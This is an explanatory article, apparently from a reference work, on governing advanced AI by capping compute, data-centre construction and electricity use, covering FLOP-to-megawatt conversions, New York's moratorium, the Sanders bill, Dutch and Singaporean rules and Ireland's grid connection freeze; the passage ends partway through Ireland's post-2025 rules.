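# Caps on Compute and Data Centres as a Way to Govern Advanced AI

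## How chips, electricity and AI training are connected

Caps on compute and data centres would govern advanced artificial intelligence by limiting the hardware it runs on. Compute means the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, or the stock of chips that supplies it. The most capable systems need tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which companies house in data centres that draw as much electricity as a town or a city. A government could limit the building of data centres, the electricity they use, the share of the world's chips that one company or state may hold, or the amount of computation used for a single AI model.

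All of these limits act on one physical chain. Electricity powers chips, chips do arithmetic, and weeks or months of arithmetic produce a trained model. Judging any of the limits requires some conversion from megawatts to chips and from chips to computation.

### The units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its total number of FLOP, written in powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is ten times 10^25. FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip or group of chips in operations per second. The total is speed multiplied by time, so slower chips can still complete a large training run if they run for long enough.

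A chip's speed depends on how many binary digits (bits) it uses for each number. Nvidia's H100, the usual standard for comparing AI chips, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on less precise 8-bit numbers. Since data centres hold chips of many makes and ages, analysts express their combined performance in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains a database of AI data centres, and its *Methodology* calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a site's peak 8-bit speed by 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

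A cluster is a set of chips connected closely enough to work together on one task. It may be only part of a data centre, because an operator can divide a site among several users or run many jobs at once.

Training builds a model, and inference runs the finished model to produce answers or actions. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that one copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips for inference. A popular service, however, runs a great many copies. The paper cites estimates that inference made up 60% of Google's energy use for machine learning from 2019 to 2021, while Nvidia estimated it at 80% to 90% of the machine learning workload. These figures predate ChatGPT, and the split may have changed since. Even so, a limit on data centres would affect the running of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

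Facility power is all the electricity a data centre can draw, in megawatts (MW), including cooling. IT power is the part that reaches the computers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's energy use divided by the energy that reaches the computers, with 1.0 as the ideal. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, according to Epoch AI. For peak conditions, such as hot summer days, Epoch assumes a ratio of 1.2 at the largest cloud companies and 1.4 elsewhere. A megawatt figure in a law is therefore ambiguous unless the law specifies whether it means facility power or IT power.

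Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real workload achieves. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study of about 500 machines, assumes 40% utilisation when estimating the hardware used for known training runs.

### What a limit can limit

A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which legal duties apply, such as reporting to a regulator. Developers may exceed a threshold, but nobody may exceed a compute cap, which is a limit on compute, power or capacity. A moratorium temporarily stops new building or new permits but does not affect existing data centres.

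These instruments can apply to different kinds of quantity. Chips are a stock, which an inspector could count on a given day. Electricity use is a flow, measured in megawatts, and a site that draws 50 MW around the clock uses 1,200 megawatt-hours a day. The FLOP in a training run are a total that builds up until the run ends. Sastry and colleagues distinguish the capacity of hardware from the compute used to train a particular model. They note that a regulator can check one against the other, since a cluster's specifications show whether it could have trained a model of a given size.

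A limit on chips or electricity does not cap the total computation used in a training run, because the developer can train for longer. Training runs have already been getting longer. The duration of the largest ones grew by a factor of 1.4 a year between 2019 and 2025, according to figures that Pilz and colleagues cite.

### Why compute rather than data or algorithms

AI development requires data, algorithms and compute as technical inputs, and people who know how to combine them. A government could in principle try to control any of these. Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, make the fullest argument for choosing compute. They argue that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that its supply chain is concentrated.

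Large clusters are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a machine with 20,000 H100s announced by Amazon's cloud business. At 10.2 kW for each eight-chip server, it would draw more than 25 MW before counting networking, storage or cooling. Facilities of this kind need permits and a grid connection, and their cooling equipment is visible from above. Epoch AI uses these signs to find sites, and its database covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026, according to its *AI data centers* page. That is a large share for outsiders working mostly from public documents and satellite images, but it leaves out more than half. Satellite images also do not show what a data centre is used for, and most large ones host ordinary computing.

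Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip that is busy with one job also cannot do another at the same time. Once data and algorithms are public, anyone can copy them at almost no cost, and deleting the original leaves the copies in circulation. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, and failed. Chips can also get past restrictions. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of that country's total compute. But smugglers have to move every chip physically, and each one that goes to China is unavailable to other buyers.

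Compute is also easy to quantify, because chips can be counted and their speed, memory and bandwidth can be measured. Talent is much harder to measure. Citation counts are a poor guide to a scientist's value to an AI project, and governments that respect civil liberties have few ways to ration people anyway.

Sastry and colleagues found in 2024 that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. They also found that Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. Manufacturing is still this concentrated. TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Chip design is less concentrated. In the same report, Nvidia accounts for a little over 60% of total AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest.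 The two Nvidia percentages measure different markets, but the lower one better indicates how much hardware a regulator would reach through Nvidia alone.

Sastry and colleagues rate each input to AI as high, medium or low on four properties: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and supply chain concentration. Only compute scores high on all four. Data score low on detectability and supply chain concentration and medium on the other two. Algorithms score low on detectability and excludability and medium on the other two. Talent scores low only on quantifiability.

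The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they cover only what a government can control. Whether controlling compute would also control dangerous AI is a separate question, on which Sastry and colleagues are fairly cautious. Some narrow models with dangerous uses need little compute. Better algorithms and chips lower the cost of a given capability. Someone who has stolen or downloaded a finished model can run it on modest hardware. Better data can have the same effect as better algorithms. Stanford HAI describes a language model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), thanks to careful pruning and curation of its data. So the case for governing compute is strongest for the largest general-purpose models, which need the most of it.

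### From megawatts to FLOP

Two formulas connect a power limit to a training run.

*chips = facility power ÷ all-in power per chip*

*training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds*

The all-in power per chip includes the chip's share of everything around it: the rest of the server, the network and the cooling.

Some laws on data-centre construction use 50 MW as a threshold. At about 1.4 kW per chip, a site of that size can power roughly 36,000 H100s. Together, the chips peak at 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and achieve 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 40% utilisation. Over 90 days (7.8 million seconds), they would perform 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, just above the higher of the two training-run sizes that recur in AI laws, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

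A 20 MW site holds about 14,000 of the same chips, which together reach 10^25 FLOP in about three weeks. If they keep running, they reach 10^26 in a little under seven months. A developer limited to 20 MW can therefore train the same model as a developer with 50 MW, but the training takes longer.

The figure of 1.4 kW per chip is about right for IT power and probably low for facility power. An eight-chip server at 10.2 kW uses 1.28 kW per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for networking and other IT equipment, which brings the total to 1.45 kW, and its assumptions about cooling raise that to between 1.7 and 2.0 kW. The real machine closest to the example is Colossus, which xAI built in Tennessee. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it needed 300 MW for 200,000 chips of the H100 generation in March 2025, or 1.5 kW per chip. Its 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision matches the figure of 10^15 FLOP/s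 per chip.

Numerical precision matters more, because using 8-bit numbers doubles the H100's peak speed, and Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs now use them. It is an assumption that utilisation stays at 40% with 8-bit numbers.

Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have largely replaced the H100 in the company's sales, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), puts OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 100,000 Blackwell chips of the GB200 type and more than 200 MW in December 2025. Epoch AI lists the site at 250,000 H100-equivalents in the same month. Each new chip therefore uses a little over 2 kW of IT power and does the work of two and a half H100s. The ratio of power to computing capacity is about the same at the site's larger size in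 November 2026, for which Epoch estimates 824 MW of IT power and had earlier projected 1.0 million H100-equivalents.

The table applies these numbers to the two sites, with 40% utilisation throughout. The rows at 2.0 and 2.9 kW include cooling at Epoch's higher ratio of 1.4.

| Chip and all-in power | Precision | Chips in 50 MW | FLOP in 90 days at 50 MW | Time to 10^25 FLOP at 20 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
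| H100, 1.4 kW | 16-bit | 36,000 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 20 days |
| H100, 2.0 kW | 16-bit | 25,000 | 0.8 × 10^26 | 30 days |
| H100, 1.4 kW | 8-bit | 36,000 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 10 days |
| GB200, 2.9 kW | 16-bit | 17,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 17 days |
| GB200, 2.9 kW | 8-bit | 17,000 | 2.7 × 10^26 | 8 days |

The same 50 MW yields between 0.8 and 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, before accounting for measurement error, which the section on measuring compute and power covers. With equal allowance for cooling, 17,000 of the newer chips do about three-quarters more work than 25,000 of the older ones. A cap on the number of chips would therefore have allowed much more computation with the newer generation, even if the cap itself had not changed. Chip counts can also be ambiguous, because a GB200 unit contains two processors and industry counts usually refer to the single processors.

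A fixed cap in megawatts allows more computing over time as hardware becomes more efficient. Pilz and colleagues find that the leading AI supercomputers gained 34% a year in FLOP/s per watt between 2019 and 2025, almost entirely from better chips, since cooling was already close to ideal. At that pace, the computing speed available under the cap doubles in about two years and four months.

### The present scale

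The examples of 20 and 50 MW are small compared with what companies now build. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. xAI's Colossus 2 is second at 946 MW, ahead of Abilene. Both figures exceed the city of San Diego's average draw of about 800 MW. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW in 2028 if it keeps to plan. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a 100 MW data centre as large, but no longer on the scale of frontier training.

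According to Epoch AI's figures for the same month, Colossus 2 is the largest site by compute but not by power, so a cap in megawatts and a cap in H100-equivalents would bind different companies first.

Pilz and colleagues find that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, while their power needs doubled annually. The records for a single site have since grown faster, with computing capacity doubling every seven months since August 2024 and IT power every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. These newer rates are less reliable than the longer trend because they track only the record-holder over a couple of years.

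A site with a million H100-equivalents could perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, sixty times the 10^26 mark. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned machines consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required, not counting the experiments that precede a run. Training runs might therefore have room to keep growing for some time even if the size of sites were frozen.

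Stanford HAI counts 17.1 million H100-equivalents of AI compute worldwide, a total that has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity that the company has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers.

Most AI hardware is in the United States, which held about 75% of the AI supercomputer performance in the dataset of Pilz and colleagues in March 2025. China held 15%. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's machines, but Epoch AI reached similar figures using customs records and production data. It estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Many of these machines serve customers abroad through the cloud, but they depend on building permits and power connections in the country where they are located. A US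 cap could therefore directly cover nearly three-quarters of the world's AI hardware, while a cap set by any other country could cover perhaps 15% at most.

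## Limits on building data centres

To build a large data centre, a developer needs suitably zoned land, construction and environmental permits, water and a power supply, and public bodies decide on most of these. A government that wants less building can withhold one of them. Several large projects had stalled in this way by autumn 2026 without any general ban. The Week's *Data centers*, a digest of press reports, describes how state regulators in New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline for Oracle's Project Jupiter. Oracle responded with a force majeure notice to protect itself financially if the project is late or fails. Google halted work on two sites in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review.

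A moratorium withholds permits from every project of a certain kind. Its effect depends on which permit it withholds, the project size at which it starts to apply, which users it exempts, and how it treats upgrades and projects already under way. The condition for ending it also matters, because a well-funded developer can often wait out a one-year moratorium.

Existing data centres keep running during a pause, but a pause could still have a large effect because the stock of chips grows so fast. At the 3.3-fold annual growth that Stanford HAI reports, a year in which no country added any chips would leave the world with about 30% of the compute it would otherwise have had. A ban on construction would have a much smaller effect, because companies would keep filling halls they had already built, replacing old chips with new ones, and building where the ban did not apply.

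### New York's hold on state permits

On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul issued Executive Order 62, which made New York the first US state to adopt a moratorium on large data centres. According to National Law Review, the order stops the state's Department of Environmental Conservation from reviewing applications to build or expand data centres that use, or could use, at least 50 MW. Applications that the department had accepted as complete by July 14 are exempt. Because the threshold includes potential use, a developer cannot avoid the moratorium by promising to run a large site at half load.

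The pause lasts while the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, prepares a generic environmental impact statement, a study of data centres as a class. The study covers energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities, and agencies will later use it to judge individual projects. Allison Schrager, an economist at the Manhattan Institute, says the pause will last one year (*Expect More Data Center Moratoriums*).

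The order does not affect permits from local governments. It also exempts data centres used primarily for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. The research exemption could matter for AI, because a company that trains experimental models might claim that its site is primarily for research. Whether the claim succeeded would depend on how the state interprets "research". The order suspends project-specific reviews under the state's environmental law, but developers can still buy land and arrange finance during the pause, so the delay to any one project may be shorter than the pause.

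Before Hochul issued her order, New York's legislature passed a bill with a lower size limit, which would halt development of data centres of 20 MW or more for a year. The original proposal was for three years, according to Garofalo and Adelson's *What a Data Center Moratorium Can Buy*, which argues for such pauses. The bill would also have utility regulators set new rates for data centres' power and water, and add requirements for labour and community feedback. Hochul could sign it, veto it, or ask for changes in return for her signature. It is unclear whether she has done any of these. National Law Review attributes the state's moratorium to the order alone.

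The choice between a 20 MW and a 50 MW limit makes little difference to the largest AI companies, because the biggest sites now draw around 1,000 MW. It matters more for a developer trying to stay under the limit by splitting capacity across sites. Reaching 1,000 MW takes at least 21 sites if each is smaller than 50 MW, and at least 51 if each is smaller than 20 MW.

Maine's legislature was the first in the country to pass a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul had been sceptical of a statewide moratorium but imposed one herself by executive order, with a higher threshold than legislators had chosen. An executive order is easier to undo than a statute because a governor can withdraw it without a vote.

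### The federal moratorium bill

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop data centre construction nationwide. The bill is S. 4214 in the Senate and H.R. 9442 in the House.

Under the Senate text, a site counts as an AI data centre if it is used to develop or operate AI models "at scale". A site also counts if its maximum rated capacity or peak load is above 20 MW and it is designed either to deliver at least 20 kW to a single server rack or to cool its hardware with liquid.

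The equipment test would let an inspector classify a site without knowing what runs on it. A threshold of 20 kW per rack is low for AI hardware. Two eight-chip H100 servers, at 10.2 kW each, exceed it, and Nvidia sells its GB200 chips in liquid-cooled racks of 72. An operator could avoid meeting the equipment test by putting one air-cooled H100 server in each rack, but the site would still meet the use test if it trained or ran AI models at scale.

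The Senate bill does not define "at scale" or direct any agency to define it. The use test has no minimum in megawatts, so a court might have to decide whether a 5 MW site counts. The equipment test also covers facilities that aren't used for AI. A liquid-cooled supercomputer for climate research would count if it drew more than 20 MW, because the bill has none of New York's exemptions.

Construction "may not commence or proceed" from the day the bill becomes law, so half-finished projects would have to stop, whereas New York lets completed applications continue. The bill also bars upgrades to existing AI data centres. A ban on construction alone would let operators add computing capacity by replacing old chips with newer ones that do more work on the same power. The bill does not define an upgrade, but it counts server racks as part of the data centre, so installing faster racks would probably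 count as one. Replacing a failed chip with an identical one might count as a repair.

The moratorium has no expiry date. To end it, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that ensure the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release.
- Workers benefit from the economic gains of AI, through policies that prevent job displacement and share the companies' wealth.
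- New or upgraded AI data centres do not raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they create union jobs.
- Affected communities can approve or reject each project.

One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. Read literally, some of the conditions may be impossible to meet, since any large site on a grid that burns fossil fuels adds to emissions. But the conditions would have only political force, because a later Congress could repeal the moratorium by an ordinary vote without meeting them.

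The bill would let the Secretary of Energy issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but it sets no fine for building in violation of it. It requires quarterly public reports on each data centre's energy, water, emissions, noise, wages and jobs, among other things. The reports do not have to cover the number of chips or the amount of computation, which a regulator concerned with AI capabilities would need most.

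A national ban gives companies a reason to build abroad, and the bill's export clause is meant to stop them from doing so. The Secretary of Commerce would have to ban exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for use in AI data centres, or for other large-scale AI work, to any country without comparable laws. These are laws like the ones on product approval, workers and data centres that would end the US moratorium, so a foreign country would not need a moratorium of its own. Few countries, if any, have all of these laws, so the export ban would at first cover nearly the whole world, including US allies. It would take effect before the United States had such laws itself, and ending the moratorium would not lift it.

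The legislation had little support in Congress at first. Sanders was the Senate bill's only sponsor when he introduced it in March 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the legislation with him. Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026) quotes two Democratic senators who attacked the idea. John Fetterman described such a moratorium as "China First", and Mark Warner called it "idiocy". In August, *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, from the economics newsletter Noahpinion, still found no strong move towards a federal pause. Both bills will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends in early January 2027, and supporters would then have to reintroduce them.

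Some critics on the left consider the legislation too weak. Truthdig's *Is the AI Industry Reformable?* objects that it would leave AI in the hands of the same corporations and that a future government could undo its protections for privacy and civil rights.

### Limits that do not expire

The Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy (CASSE) campaigns for an economy that stops growing and stays within ecological bounds. Its proposed Limits to AI Act would go beyond a pause by limiting the rollout of AI, the power it uses and its concentration in a single entity. In Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), Kirsten Stade presents the proposal as a response to both the loss of human control over AI and the energy use, water use and pollution of data centres. The levels of the three limits are unclear, so readers can judge the proposal's design but not how strict it would be.

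Stade bases her case partly on the growth of individual sites. The largest data centre in 2010, in downtown Chicago, could draw 0.1 GW. She puts the largest today at 2 GW, enough for 1.6 million homes, and writes that Nvidia has announced one of 10 GW. Her 2 GW figure is nearly twice the IT power of the largest AI site in Epoch AI's ranking for November 2026, although the two may not measure the same thing. Either figure supports her point that sites have grown since 2010.

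A permanent limit on electrical power avoids the main weakness of a moratorium, which is that building can resume at full speed once it ends. But it would not hold computing capacity constant, because chips keep getting more efficient. At the rate of improvement that Pilz and colleagues found, a government would have to lower the limit by about a quarter every year to keep total computing speed level. A limit on the pace of rollout has a similar problem if it counts buildings or megawatts, because each new site can do more than the last. A limit on concentration would address who controls the hardware but could let total computing capacity grow.

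### Singapore's quota

Singapore, where land and energy are scarce, paused new data centres in 2019. By 2020, data centres used about 7% of its electricity. When the government lifted the pause in 2022, it invited companies to compete for a fixed amount of capacity instead of returning to approving projects as they came. It judged them partly on energy efficiency and required a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3 or lower. In 2023 it awarded about 80 MW to Microsoft, Equinix, GDS, and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance. A 2024 government roadmap provided for at least 300 MW more.

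Under this design, the government decides how much gets built and selects the builders through a competition. Officials can release more capacity in small steps and change the conditions each time. The design depends on one authority controlling the whole territory, which is much easier in a city-state than in a federation.

Singapore's quota was not meant to restrain AI. Its full 80 MW could have powered 40,000 to 57,000 H100s, depending on cooling and other overheads, and a cluster of that size can pass 10^26 FLOP within three months. Selecting for efficiency is sensible energy policy, but it also gets more computing out of each megawatt, so a government trying to limit computing would need a quota in chips or FLOP/s as well.

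### The Dutch ban and the three towers

In February 2022, after a dispute over a very large site that Meta planned at Zeewolde, the Dutch government barred new hyperscale data centres for nine months. It later made the ban permanent, with exceptions for two areas in the north. The rule defines a hyperscale data centre as one that covers more than 10 hectares and has a power connection of at least 70 MW.

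Microsoft nevertheless won approval for a single project split into three towers, each below the size limit, because the ban assessed each tower separately. Three buildings just under 70 MW could together draw almost 210 MW, enough for about 150,000 H100s at 1.4 kW per chip. Another weakness is that the definition requires both a large area and a large power supply, so a tall building on a small plot falls outside it however much electricity it uses.

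A size limit therefore needs an aggregation rule, which determines when several buildings count as one. The Senate bill's rule is fairly thorough. It combines buildings on a single site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" if the same entity owns or operates them, or if their owners or operators are under common control. It applies whether one company or several occupy the premises. Under this wording, three neighbouring towers operated by Microsoft would count as one data centre, even if a different subsidiary owned each tower.

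Regulators can apply a common-control rule only if they know who controls each project, but developers often file applications through companies set up for a single site. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, proposes banning the use of shell companies, subsidiaries and other third parties to supply information anonymously. Its proposal concerns public records, but a regulator adding up one company's buildings would need the same disclosure.

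A company could also split a project over time, building 45 MW this year and 45 MW on the next plot two years later, so the rule has to count existing capacity together with each addition. New York's order partly addresses this, because it covers the expansion of data centres as well as new ones. Splitting a project across distant sites is harder to deal with, because companies can connect sites many kilometres apart with optical fibre and use them for one training run. "Otherwise connected" might cover such a link, but it might equally mean only a shared road or substation. A law on AI would need to specify whether fibre links count.

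### Who can refuse permission

In the United States, most refusals so far have come from cities and counties, through their control over land use. Garofalo and Adelson counted about 100 local moratoria by mid-2026, mostly in the Midwest and Southeast. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November's elections. A local refusal covers only a small area, so a developer can try the next county.

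States control environmental permits and regulate utilities. They also define the powers of their local governments, so they can usually override a town's decision to approve or refuse a project. Texas announced its own pause in August 2026, pending a state audit, and also limits connections to its grid (see the next section). Ohio, Oregon and Arizona took the milder step of suspending tax breaks, so companies can still build there, but without some or all of the public money that earlier projects received.

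National governments in smaller countries often hold power over data centre construction directly, as in Singapore, or can bind local planners, as in the Netherlands. Norwegian lawmakers are considering a licensing system that would let the state decide on each project. Governments can also use this power to speed up construction. The European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would create zones with a 12-month limit on permitting, according to Legal 500's *Data Centres* (2026).

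US federal law does not appear to override state moratoria on building data centres on private land. Congress could pass a law that overrides them, because it can regulate interstate commerce and valid federal law prevails over state law. Under Supreme Court precedent, it could remove the need for a state permit but could not order state officials to issue one. In an executive order of December 2025, President Trump called for a federal law to displace many state rules on AI, but he told officials not to propose displacing state laws on data centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

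Federal facilities are generally immune from state permitting unless Congress waives the immunity, as the AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* explains. Congress waived it for air pollution in the Clean Air Act. A data centre on a military base might therefore go ahead in a state with a moratorium, though the immunity is less certain to protect a private company leasing the land. AI Now wants Congress to make data centres on public land comply with state and local permitting decisions, including refusals.

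S. 4214 would work in the opposite direction. It would stop states from allowing AI data centres that federal law prohibited, but it has no clause cancelling stricter state rules. After the moratorium ended, the bill's conditions would give affected communities a veto that many lack today.

### Arguments over a pause

In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution accept that companies need to be accountable for their data centres, but object that a moratorium does not provide that accountability. Garofalo and Adelson reply that governments need time to create that accountability. In their view, officials must decide whether to subsidise data centres, how to charge them for power and water, and how the public should take part in choosing sites, and cannot do so properly while new proposals keep arriving.

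The two positions are compatible if officials use the pause to prepare, since otherwise it would only postpone the same decisions. New York's order requires an environmental study, guidance on benefits for local communities, a working group on grid connections and a review of water rules.

The industry's allies put more weight on competition with China. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted by Reason, suggests renaming the federal bill the "Hand China the Lead on AI Act". The bill's export clause would partly address this concern by keeping American hardware out of foreign AI data centres, but it would not stop China from making its own chips.

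How long the United States would keep its lead in hardware under a freeze depends on how fast China can build. By Epoch AI's estimates, the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If the American stock stayed fixed and China's grew at the worldwide rate of 3.3-fold a year, China would catch up in about 20 months. It would probably take longer, because China cannot freely buy the best chips. A one-year pause would therefore be unlikely to put China ahead, but the open-ended moratorium in S. 4214 could.

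The economic objection is more immediate. Noahpinion describes data centre construction as the main source of US growth and warns that widespread bans would cause people to lose jobs and retirement savings. The same article supports long-run limits on the physical resources devoted to AI, so its objection is largely to the timing.

MacCarthy and Klaus think that slower building could help the industry. They cite an October 2026 estimate by the research firm Gartner that companies will spend $7 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. If companies are overbuilding because each fears falling behind, a limit on all of them could reduce their losses. A freeze would also protect companies that already own capacity (see the section on shares of compute).

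MacCarthy and Klaus also expect scarce capacity to push developers away from training larger models and towards inference, which earns the revenue. Such a shift would matter a great deal for AI governance, but this is a prediction in an opinion article. A company that believed its next model would give it a decisive lead might instead ration customers' access to free capacity for training.

People also disagree about the local costs and benefits of data centres. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute told Reason that tax revenue from data centres helped Loudoun County, Virginia, to cut its car tax. Food & Water Watch (2026), a campaign group that supports the federal bill, emphasises higher electricity prices. It reports that US residential rates rose 31% from 2020 to 2025, compared with 4% in the previous five years. Consumer prices in general rose by about a quarter from 2020 to 2025,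 so data centres can account for only part of the increase. The group also says that one hyperscale data centre can use as much energy as 2 million households. Stade's comparison with homes implies that this would be 2.5 GW, which is closer to the size of the campuses now planned than of those in operation.

Ireland offers stronger evidence, because data centres make up so much of its electricity demand. They used 23% of the country's electricity last year, according to *The Case for a Temporary Moratorium on Large Data Centers in Europe* (Thorne, Gomez Delgado and colleagues, 2026). The article puts the cost to the average household at €360 between 2015 and 2023, or about €40 a year, while data centres directly employ 0.1% of the workforce. It calls for a Europe-wide pause until the European Commission has shown why Europe needs to triple its data centre capacity. It also argues that capacity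 is being wasted, citing evidence that many European data centres are underused.

Reason also argues that towns that do not want data centres can already refuse them, and that a national ban would take the decision away from towns that want them. Supporters of federal action reply that local refusals mostly move the building elsewhere. Opponents of moratoria agree that this happens. Schrager writes that if one state does not build data centres, another will, and Noahpinion argues that sites in Texas would sustain AI progress just as well as sites in New York.

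This point weakens as more states join. MacCarthy and Klaus cite an estimate that 41% of planned US capacity is in states that back a pause, though those states have not necessarily enacted one. Public opinion has also shifted quickly. In Heatmap News polls reported by Noahpinion, support for a data centre nearby fell from 43% in August 2025 to 21% about a year later, while opposition rose from 42% to 71%.

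Voters who oppose a nearby data centre do not necessarily support a limit on AI. Most of the state and local measures concern utility bills, water, noise and land, and officials can satisfy those concerns with cleaner power, higher charges or a different site. New York's pause can end once the state finishes its environmental study, even if nobody has examined any AI models.

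## Limits on electricity use

A data centre with every permit still needs power, and most data centres get it from a public grid. Grid operators, utility regulators and governments can therefore restrain data centres in four ways. They can refuse a connection or make the applicant wait for one. They can order large users to cut their demand when electricity is short. They can require a minimum efficiency. They can also cap the power (in megawatts) or energy (in megawatt-hours) used by a site, a company or a country.

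| Instrument | What it limits | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing or queuing connections | New demand on the grid | Growth at sites that already have a connection, and sites with their own power plants |
| Emergency cuts | Demand during hours of shortage | Nearly all of the year's electricity use |
| Efficiency standards | Energy spent on cooling and other overheads | The amount of computing, and therefore total use |
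| A fixed total | Power (MW) or energy (MWh) | The computing done with each unit of electricity |

Only a fixed total is a cap. The other three are much more common because governments adopted them to protect the grid, household bills or the climate, not to restrain AI.

### Dublin's connection freeze

Ireland has more than 80 data centres, mostly around Dublin, according to ITPro's *Data centers gobbled up 23% of Ireland’s electricity supply in 2025* (2026). In November 2021 the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), the country's independent energy regulator, tightened the terms for connecting new ones. EirGrid, which runs the high-voltage network, had advised the CRU about network constraints and security of supply (Oireachtas, 2024). The network companies had to rank data centres by location, whether they had generators on site, and how far they could reduce their demand when required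 (Oireachtas, 2022).

The CRU said that a moratorium would be inappropriate and contrary to government policy. But the network companies could offer a connection only if it was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. A briefing by the law firm William Fry, *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, describes the result as a de facto moratorium. ITPro reports that until late 2025, developers had to generate their own electricity or build outside the Dublin area.

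The Central Statistics Office calculates data centres' electricity use from meter readings. The growth rates below follow from its totals.

| Year | Data centres' use (GWh) | Growth on previous year | Share of Irish electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,490 | 14% | 9% |
| 2020 | 3,030 | 22% | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 32% | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 31% | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 20% | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 10% | 22% |
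| 2025 | 7,663 | 10% | 23% |

Irish data centres nearly doubled their electricity use during the freeze, from a yearly average of about 460 MW in 2021 to 875 MW in 2025. They accounted for four-fifths of the growth in the country's electricity demand over those four years.

The freeze applied only to new connections, so operators who already had a contract could keep building and filling their data halls. Fox (2023), in *Data centres increased electricity consumption by 30% in 2022*, attributes the first year's increase both to existing data centres using more power and to new ones joining the grid. Operators still have unused contracted capacity, and according to the CRU, EirGrid forecasts that contracted demand alone will raise data centres' consumption from 9.4 TWh in 2025 to 14.6 TWh in 2034, or 31% of national demand. That forecast may be too high, because its 2025 figure is well above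 the 7.7 TWh metered that year, though the two figures may use different definitions of a data centre.

Growth did slow to about 10% a year in 2024 and 2025. The timing fits a freeze that takes two or three years to take effect, because developers first finish the projects they already have contracts for. ITPro also recalls that the International Energy Agency predicted two years earlier that data centres would use a third of Irish electricity by 2026, which now looks much too high. But there is no way to know how fast demand would have grown without the freeze. Part of the slowdown could also come from how consumption is measured. According to the background notes to the Central Statistics Office's *Metered Electricity Consumption by Data Centres increased by 10% in 2025*, the data cover meters on the mains network. Electricity that a data centre generates and uses itself would presumably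 be missing, and the freeze encouraged developers to generate their own.

### Ireland's rules since December 2025

In December 2025 the CRU replaced the freeze with a requirement to build generation. Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025), another law firm's briefing, explains how the requirement varies with the maximum power a site may import from the grid. This maximum is measured in megavolt-amperes (MVA), and for a data centre one MVA is close to one megawatt.

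- At 10 MVA or more, the developer must provide generation or storage that matches the site's full import capacity and takes part in the wholesale market. It can stand on the site or be "electrically close" to it, and several data centres may be able to share one plant.
- From 1 MVA up to 10 MVA, the site must have a generator of its own that can meet its full demand.
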